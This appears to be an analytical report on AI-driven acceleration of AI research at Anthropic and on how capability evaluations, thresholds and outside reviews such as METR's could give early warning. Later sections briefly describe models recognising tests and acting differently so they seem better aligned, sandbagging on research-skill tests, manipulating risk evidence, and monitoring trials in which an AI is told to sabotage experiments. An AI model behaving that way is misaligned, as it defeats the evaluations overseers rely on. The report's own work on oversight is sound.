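A speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasts in the update now have the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The new forecasts are based on a comparison of several methods.

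| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
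| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of the methods rely on the same few sources, mainly METR's estimate and Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the overall pace were 1.4 times the baseline and AI had caused only half of the acceleration, the AI-caused speed-up would be 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues use that value for May 2026, so Anthropic would be about six months further back on their path.

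The February date is the most fragile. It comes from running the AI Futures Model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched the 1.7 estimate. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group, less than 4% of runs had reached 1.7 by then. The forecast therefore relies on runs that had seemed very unlikely three months earlier. A miss this large may mean the model itself is wrong, and the update reaches no firm conclusion about the cause. Requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well makes the date later, because it removes many of those in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

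The forecast from automation levels depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 90% around the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures would reach 90% early in 2027. But a person still supervises the work that Claude leads, and the last step, to an AI worth more than the best human team, might take much longer than either curve suggests.

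The least supported step is the inference from faster progress on well-specified tasks to an AI that can replace human researchers. All the methods rely on the assumption that whatever drove the past year's gains will also give AI the judgement that people still provide in research. TasteVal's results support this assumption for short experiments, but nobody has comparable evidence for choosing the direction of a whole company's research.

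### Which capability did the work

METR has not published figures for how much AI sped up each stage of model training, so the evidence about which capability caused the speedup is indirect. The clearest evidence is a researcher's remark that implementing an idea used to take a day or two. This suggests that the speedup came from AI doing research engineering, while people still choose many of the ideas.

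However, faster coding alone may not be enough to make AI progress 1.7 times as fast. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI and now took none, and they kept the same mix of tasks, labour uplift would be 2. Under Redwood Research's exponents, AI progress would then be 1.3 times as fast. A speedup of 1.7 would require that researchers had moved towards methods that need more code, or that AI was also speeding up other parts of their work. Both seem likely, given how much code Anthropic now produces and how much of its other research Claude takes part in.

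Research taste probably explains little of the early acceleration. On TasteVal's trend, public models passed the best human experts only around mid-2026, more than half a year after Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. Better taste could have contributed since then, and internal models may have had it earlier.

The speedup does not seem to have required AI to work unaided for long periods either. METR reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it may soon. Faster chip production can't explain the speedup, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Cheaper inference may have let researchers use more agents, but no published evidence separates the effect of having more agents from the effect of their greater skill.

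*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI research may be more like mathematics than like entrepreneurship, because the models that produced the acceleration still can't run a medium-sized internet business. That fits Patel's view that AI research has plenty of problems with checkable answers. But METR's measure of progress also uses well-specified tasks, where research on such problems should help most. The argument would be stronger if models were also improving twice as fast at running a business.

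## How evaluations could give early warning

METR's assessment came out about a year after Anthropic's progress began to speed up. To give earlier warning, evaluations would have to track something that changes before the pace of progress does. A company would also have to decide in advance what result should trigger an alarm, and set that threshold low enough to leave time to act.

### How much notice an alarm gives

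Suppose a model's score on some measure of ability doubles every three months. A company sets its alarm two doublings below the level it considers dangerous, at a quarter of that level, so models will take six months to get from the alarm to the danger. But if the company tests every three months, a model could pass the alarm level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. If analysing the results takes two more months, only one month is left to act. In general,

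time to act = n × d − g − a

where n is the number of doublings between alarm and danger, d is the doubling time, g is the gap between tests and a is the time the analysis takes.

| Change to the example | Months from alarm to danger | Months left to act |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 1 |
| Tests every month | 6 | 3 |
| Alarm three doublings below the danger level | 9 | 4 |
| Second doubling takes 80% as long as the first | 5.4 | 0.4 |
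| Each doubling takes 2 months | 4 | none (1 month late) |
| Tests every six months | 6 | none (2 months late) |

An alarm designed for steady progress may give too little warning if progress accelerates, because acceleration shortens the time between the alarm and the capability it warns about. The doubling time is also uncertain. TasteVal estimates that skill at choosing experiments doubles every 1.7 to 5 months. With the other numbers unchanged, the alarm could come anywhere from 1.6 months too late to 5 months earlier than needed.

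A company that needed six months to respond would have to set its alarm to go off 11 months, or about 3.7 doublings, before models reached the danger level. The alarm would therefore have to be set at roughly a thirteenth of that level. If the danger level were a time horizon of one working month, the alarm would go off at 13 hours, which the best models passed in the first half of 2026. An alarm this early is easy to dismiss because the models that set it off still seem far from dangerous.

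Anthropic's first safety policy had such a margin, with tests that were supposed to detect a dangerous ability before the company had scaled up its models by another factor of six. According to Anthropic's history of policy changes (2026), some tests weren't designed to establish this margin, and the company's methods couldn't predict it confidently anyway. The company also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Better tests are worth having, but in the example above the longer interval would take away more time than the alarm provides.

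A fixed margin also lasts less time as progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of normal progress in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts 9.8 months. At twice the pace, it lasts 4.9 months, slightly less than the five months that testing and analysis take in the example.

### Which signals come first

Benchmarks for single skills, such as debugging or choosing experiments, can give the earliest signal, because a company can run them before any employee has used a new model. Before AI progress speeds up, staff still have to adopt the model, get more done with it and turn the extra work into better models. The other instruments measure these later steps.

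| Instrument | When it can first respond | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for single skills | When a model finishes training, or earlier | High scores may not carry over to real research |
| Controlled uplift trials | When researchers have learned to use the model | They are slow, and many people won't work without AI |
| Staff surveys | After a few weeks of use | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
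| Share of work that AI does | When teams have handed work over | It doesn't show whether progress is faster |
| Measured acceleration | After several better models | The speed-up has already happened |

Benchmarks can show that AI is getting closer to automating research, but they may not show how far away it still is, as Chan and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. An uplift trial gives a better idea of the remaining distance. The paper proposes one that compares people working alone, AI working alone and mixed teams on the same tasks.

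A drop in how much people add to an AI's performance could be a better warning than the AI's score with or without them. Suppose an AI scores 55 alone and 70 in a team with people, so people add 15 points. If the next model scores 68 alone and 72 in a team, they add only 4, and the company could soon run such tasks without them. But their contribution is harder to measure than either score, because the people in each trial differ in skill and the result depends on whether they supervise the AI or work alongside it.

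The order in the table isn't strict. In February 2026 Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's R&D work, although the company's benchmark index had been rising faster since October. METR thinks factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. Claude was also doing large pieces of work under close direction before it led much of the work, so a company that counts only the work AI leads will miss the earlier stage.

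Measured acceleration comes last partly because it takes time to distinguish from measurement error. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, and each model's score can be wrong by two points in either direction. If the pace doubles, the newest model will be one point above the old trend after a month. The gap will take more than two months to exceed the error in a single score, and it will take longer to rule out that one unusually good model explains the gap.

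Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose as newer models were included. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 times the old pace in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.7 times in the documentation for a Haiku model, to METR's estimate of 1.9 times. This surprised even well-informed outsiders such as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

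### The metrics Chan and colleagues propose

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Some measure how far companies have automated AI R&D, or how fast AI is improving. Others measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human supervision the research needs and how much it gets. If AI produces ten times as many experiments but people check only twice as many, the gap grows even when the rate of mistakes per experiment stays the same.

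| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI R&D tests; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; how often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; falls in the compute needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | How much AI helps staff; what part AI plays in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's output; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
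| Company data | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of R&D spending; lists of actions AI may take without approval |

The permission lists could be an unusually early signal, because a company has to let agents start large training runs without approval before that autonomy can speed up its progress. The lists are also easy to keep, although an unused permission means little. Time records would show whether people are moving from writing code to checking it, but they are harder to collect because they require software that tracks what employees do, which raises privacy problems.

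Compute's share of spending is hard to interpret. If a company spends $1 billion on researchers and raises its compute spending from $4 billion to $9 billion, compute's share rises from 80% to 90%. That could mean agents are replacing researchers, or only that training runs have got bigger. How the company divides its compute helps to distinguish these explanations, because automation should increase the part used to run models inside the company. Headcount is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues treat falling headcount as a sign of automation, but one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the company's faster progress.

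For these reasons, they recommend using the metrics together. A company might let AI take part in more of its important decisions, which would be less worrying if the AI's output had become more reliable. If defects were rising at the same time, people would be relying more on AI just as it needed more checking.

OpenAI combines signals in a self-improvement index but has not disclosed their weights, which makes the index hard to use as a public warning. For example, an index could combine a coding score that rises from 60 to 90 with a research-judgement score that stays at 20. With equal weights, the index would rise from 40 to 55. If coding counted for only a fifth, it would rise from 28 to 34. An alarm set at 50 would go off only with equal weights, even though the models are the same. Outsiders also couldn't tell a real rise from a change in the weights. OpenAI could address this by publishing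 the weights, or giving them to an auditor, before it scores the next model.

### A signal for each capability

Chan and colleagues find that existing tests mostly cover software engineering and provide little information about other parts of research. These tests cover the candidate bottleneck capabilities just as unevenly.

| Capability | Best available signal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research engineering | Success on tasks from a company's own R&D | Outsiders can't run these tests |
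| Research judgement | TasteVal's compute multiplier | It doesn't cover slow experiments or choosing a research direction |
| Long unaided work | METR's time horizon, checked against success on real work | There are few long tasks, and most are tidy |
| Learning from little data and experience | Improvement over a series of related projects | No standard test exists |
| Cheap inference | Cost of a finished research task at a fixed quality | Published prices are mostly for answering test questions |
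| Chip design, chip production and robotics | Time from design to volume production; failures per robot-hour | Company records are private, and AI's contribution is hard to isolate |

Evaluations cover learning from experience least well, although it could matter more than anything else on the list. An easy first step would be to measure how much better an agent performs when it keeps its notes from earlier projects. If that gain grew with every new model, a company would have early warning that the ability was developing.

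Chip production needs less urgent monitoring than AI's software skills. Factories take years to build, so even slow public statistics could give useful notice of a change. Software skills may double several times in one year, so annual tests can miss their entire rise to a dangerous level.

Even a good signal for one capability may give a false alarm about AI progress as a whole, because another limit can hold progress back. A company could combine the signals in a rule such as "sound the alarm if AI matches our researchers at choosing experiments and can finish most of the engineering unaided". This fits the evidence better than waiting for a single score, but it could fail if progress sped up in a way the rule didn't cover.

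### What the companies have promised to act on

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, which Cotra still described as the latest in November. It covers AI that can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams in fields important to international security. For now the company tests only for AI R&D, which it considers easier to assess and able to bring on all the other dangers quickly. It will treat the threshold as crossed in either of two cases:

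1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

The second case requires the pace to be twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

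In April Anthropic clarified that its threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, after readers noticed that the February wording could also mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. By Redwood Research's exponents, doubling productivity makes AI progress only about 1.3 times as fast, so the threshold would have been reached much earlier under that reading.

Anthropic used to have a lower threshold too. From March 2025 its policy distinguished AI that could fully automate entry-level research from AI that could dramatically speed up progress. The 2026 policy has no separate entry-level threshold for AI R&D, though Anthropic writes in it that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible. A doubling would come before the full automation of research, but too late to give early warning of acceleration.

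Anthropic could lower the alarm threshold to 1.3 times the old pace. If the gain over the old pace doubled every three months, progress would take 5.2 months to go from 1.3 to 2 times that pace, and the delays in the earlier example would use up all but about a week of that. METR, with far better data than most evaluators get, also couldn't rule out a speedup of either 1.3 or 3 times. An alarm based on this measure would often be wrong, so an earlier alarm would have to use a measure that responds sooner, such as the share of entry-level research that AI can do.

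OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. The lagging indicator is that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

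That threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. If normal progress is ninefold a year, twice the pace is 81-fold a year and five times the pace is about 59,000-fold. The "High" level comes earlier but is hard to measure, because researchers differ in how much they would gain from an assistant.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. One applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. The company gives no number for "substantially", so two people could disagree about whether a 1.5-fold speed-up counts. To cover the gap between tests, Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" on its early-warning tests, meant to catch a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round. With a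 three-month doubling time and tests three months apart, the threshold has to be at least one doubling below the dangerous level, plus two thirds of a doubling to allow for two months of analysis.

The thresholds also trigger different responses. When Anthropic's is crossed, the company plans ambitious security research, central logs of all its important AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. It recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to withstand the best state hackers, but it doesn't promise to achieve this alone. It doesn't promise to pause either, though it says it may. Logs can start within weeks, whereas that level of security could take years, so how much warning a company needs depends heavily on which measures it plans to have ready.

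### How Anthropic's February report ruled out danger

Anthropic's risk reports are the best available test of whether such an alarm works. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the company could no longer use them to show that the model couldn't automate research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest possible answer was a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimous.

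Five employees first gave higher answers. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If others had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out, so the corrections could only make the model look less capable.

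One of the five never gave a direct answer, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no". Employees also read in the survey's opening line that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and a heading mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see". The small sample was a lesser problem, because even 16 people could have been informative with better answer options. If a fifth of all staff had thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, there would be only about a 3% chance that none of 16 randomly chosen people thought so.

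METR's most important objection was that Anthropic was trying to rule out AI replacing researchers, when progress could speed up enormously without that. People could still choose the direction while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. A survey about replacing researchers would not detect this speedup. METR recommended tracking both algorithmic efficiency and AI R&D spending instead, because these could show a change sooner.

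METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests hadn't found such abilities, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Neither kind of evidence is much use for early warning. Evidence from months of public use comes too late, and a company that keeps a model private never gets it.

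The review took from March 6 to April 27. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

### The August report and METR's reply

Anthropic's second report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered its models as of July 15, including one called Model 2 that the company had no plans to release. According to 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. It was slightly stronger overall than Claude Mythos 5, the best model the company had announced, scoring 162.8 to 161.3 on Anthropic's capability index.

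Anthropic concluded that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast, so the threshold hadn't been reached. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic's most concrete tests had saturated, and it was seeing early signs of acceleration.

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

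Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but that estimate was far too uncertain to show with confidence which side of the threshold the company was on. The policy also applies if the company *expects* a doubling. A company that is close to a doubling and sees early signs of acceleration has good reason to expect one soon.

On November 5, 113 days after the date the report covered, METR published its conclusions. It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If the relevant ability doubled every three months, it would have doubled 1.2 times in those 113 days, more than half of the two-doubling margin in the earlier example.

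Anthropic's process failed to give early warning, even though the company had a written threshold, indicators close to it and an outside reviewer with unusual access. The public learned nearly four months late that the company might have crossed the threshold. The review and the company's own reporting took up most of that time, so better benchmarks alone wouldn't have prevented the delay.

### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

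Saturation is a problem for early warning because a test stops measuring progress just as models approach the level that matters. Chan and colleagues note that Opus 4.6 had also saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. A company can write harder tests, but without past results nobody knows which score should trigger an alarm or how fast scores usually rise. Running the old and new tests side by side on a few models would help, if the company had the harder test ready before models saturated the old one.

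At least one of Anthropic's tests, CoBench, still leaves models room to improve. It measures success on tasks from the company's own R&D. 新智元 reports that Model 2 completed 62.8% of them, eight points more than Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's researchers succeed on 85%. If models gained another eight points every three months, they would match the researchers in a little over eight months. This forecast is rough because the last tasks may be the hardest, but Anthropic could still use the shrinking gap to the human score as an early warning by committing to act when models reach, for example, 75%.

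Models can also recognise tests. Chan and colleagues warn that they increasingly do so and change their behaviour, which could make them look better aligned than they are. Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes as a limitation of its August assessment of misalignment. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of its research skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

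Even a moderate underestimate could make the warning come too late. If a test shows half of a model's real ability, the warning comes one doubling late. In the original example, that is three months, and the company had only one month to spare. Tests can underestimate a model even without deception. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had run some of its tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

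A model can recognise a benchmark as a test more easily than it can real work. It would also find staff surveys, spending records and the time between model generations harder to influence than benchmark results. Later signals therefore tend to be harder for a model to distort, which gives a company reason to keep collecting them even when it has good benchmarks. This protection may weaken as models do more of the risk assessment. Anthropic says in its policy that evidence at that stage could be suspect because AI systems might have manipulated it. Its August report already includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

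Chan and colleagues propose testing a company's monitoring as well as its models. Researchers would instruct an AI to sabotage experiments or hide a flaw in the code, then count how often the company's safeguards caught it. This test would not show whether a model would try such a thing unprompted.

### Who gets to see the data

An outside forecaster who looked only at public models in summer 2026 would have missed Model 2. Outsiders may have no data on a model the company never releases. The most useful date for early warning is therefore the day staff first use a model.

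METR's access has grown, but so have the redactions.

| METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated R&D | The report, extra documents and written answers | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| August report, misalignment | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| August report, automated R&D, and the wider assessment of acceleration | The private report, internal data and interviews | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

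Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and expect different terms in future. The pattern in the table makes sense, since a company has little to remove from a review if the reviewer saw few secrets. But it means that the more a reviewer knows, the more the public has to trust them.

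An evaluator can get access to several companies at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information on how the companies used them. Regular evaluations of this kind could use the same tests at every company, which would show whether Anthropic's acceleration is unusual.

Governments are in a weaker position to test models than their role suggests. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this access has come under threat. The institute's own *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Testing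 a model shortly before release would be too late for those risks, yet the institute says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

On November 30 the AI Security Institute followed this with its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI. The primer covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. The institute worries that AI could progress too fast for people to measure new abilities, assess the risks and test safeguards. It also warns that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next.

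Two simple records would help assess these worries. One is the number of days between staff first using a model and the company finishing its safety tests. If that number stays the same while new generations arrive twice as fast, oversight is falling behind. The other is the share of research steps in building the next model that no person reviews.

Because some of this data is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. But totals could hide a sharp speedup at one company. If three companies progress at their old pace and a fourth of equal size doubles its pace, the average is only 1.25 times the old pace. Officials would therefore need each company's figures, even if the public saw only the combined ones.

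Some oversight can come from within a company. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The company must also brief it regularly. Mowshowitz wants more oversight and endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence. A subpoena could get lawmakers the redacted parts of METR's report, but those parts describe the company in October. To get a warning in time, lawmakers would need the evaluation results for each new model within days of its first use.
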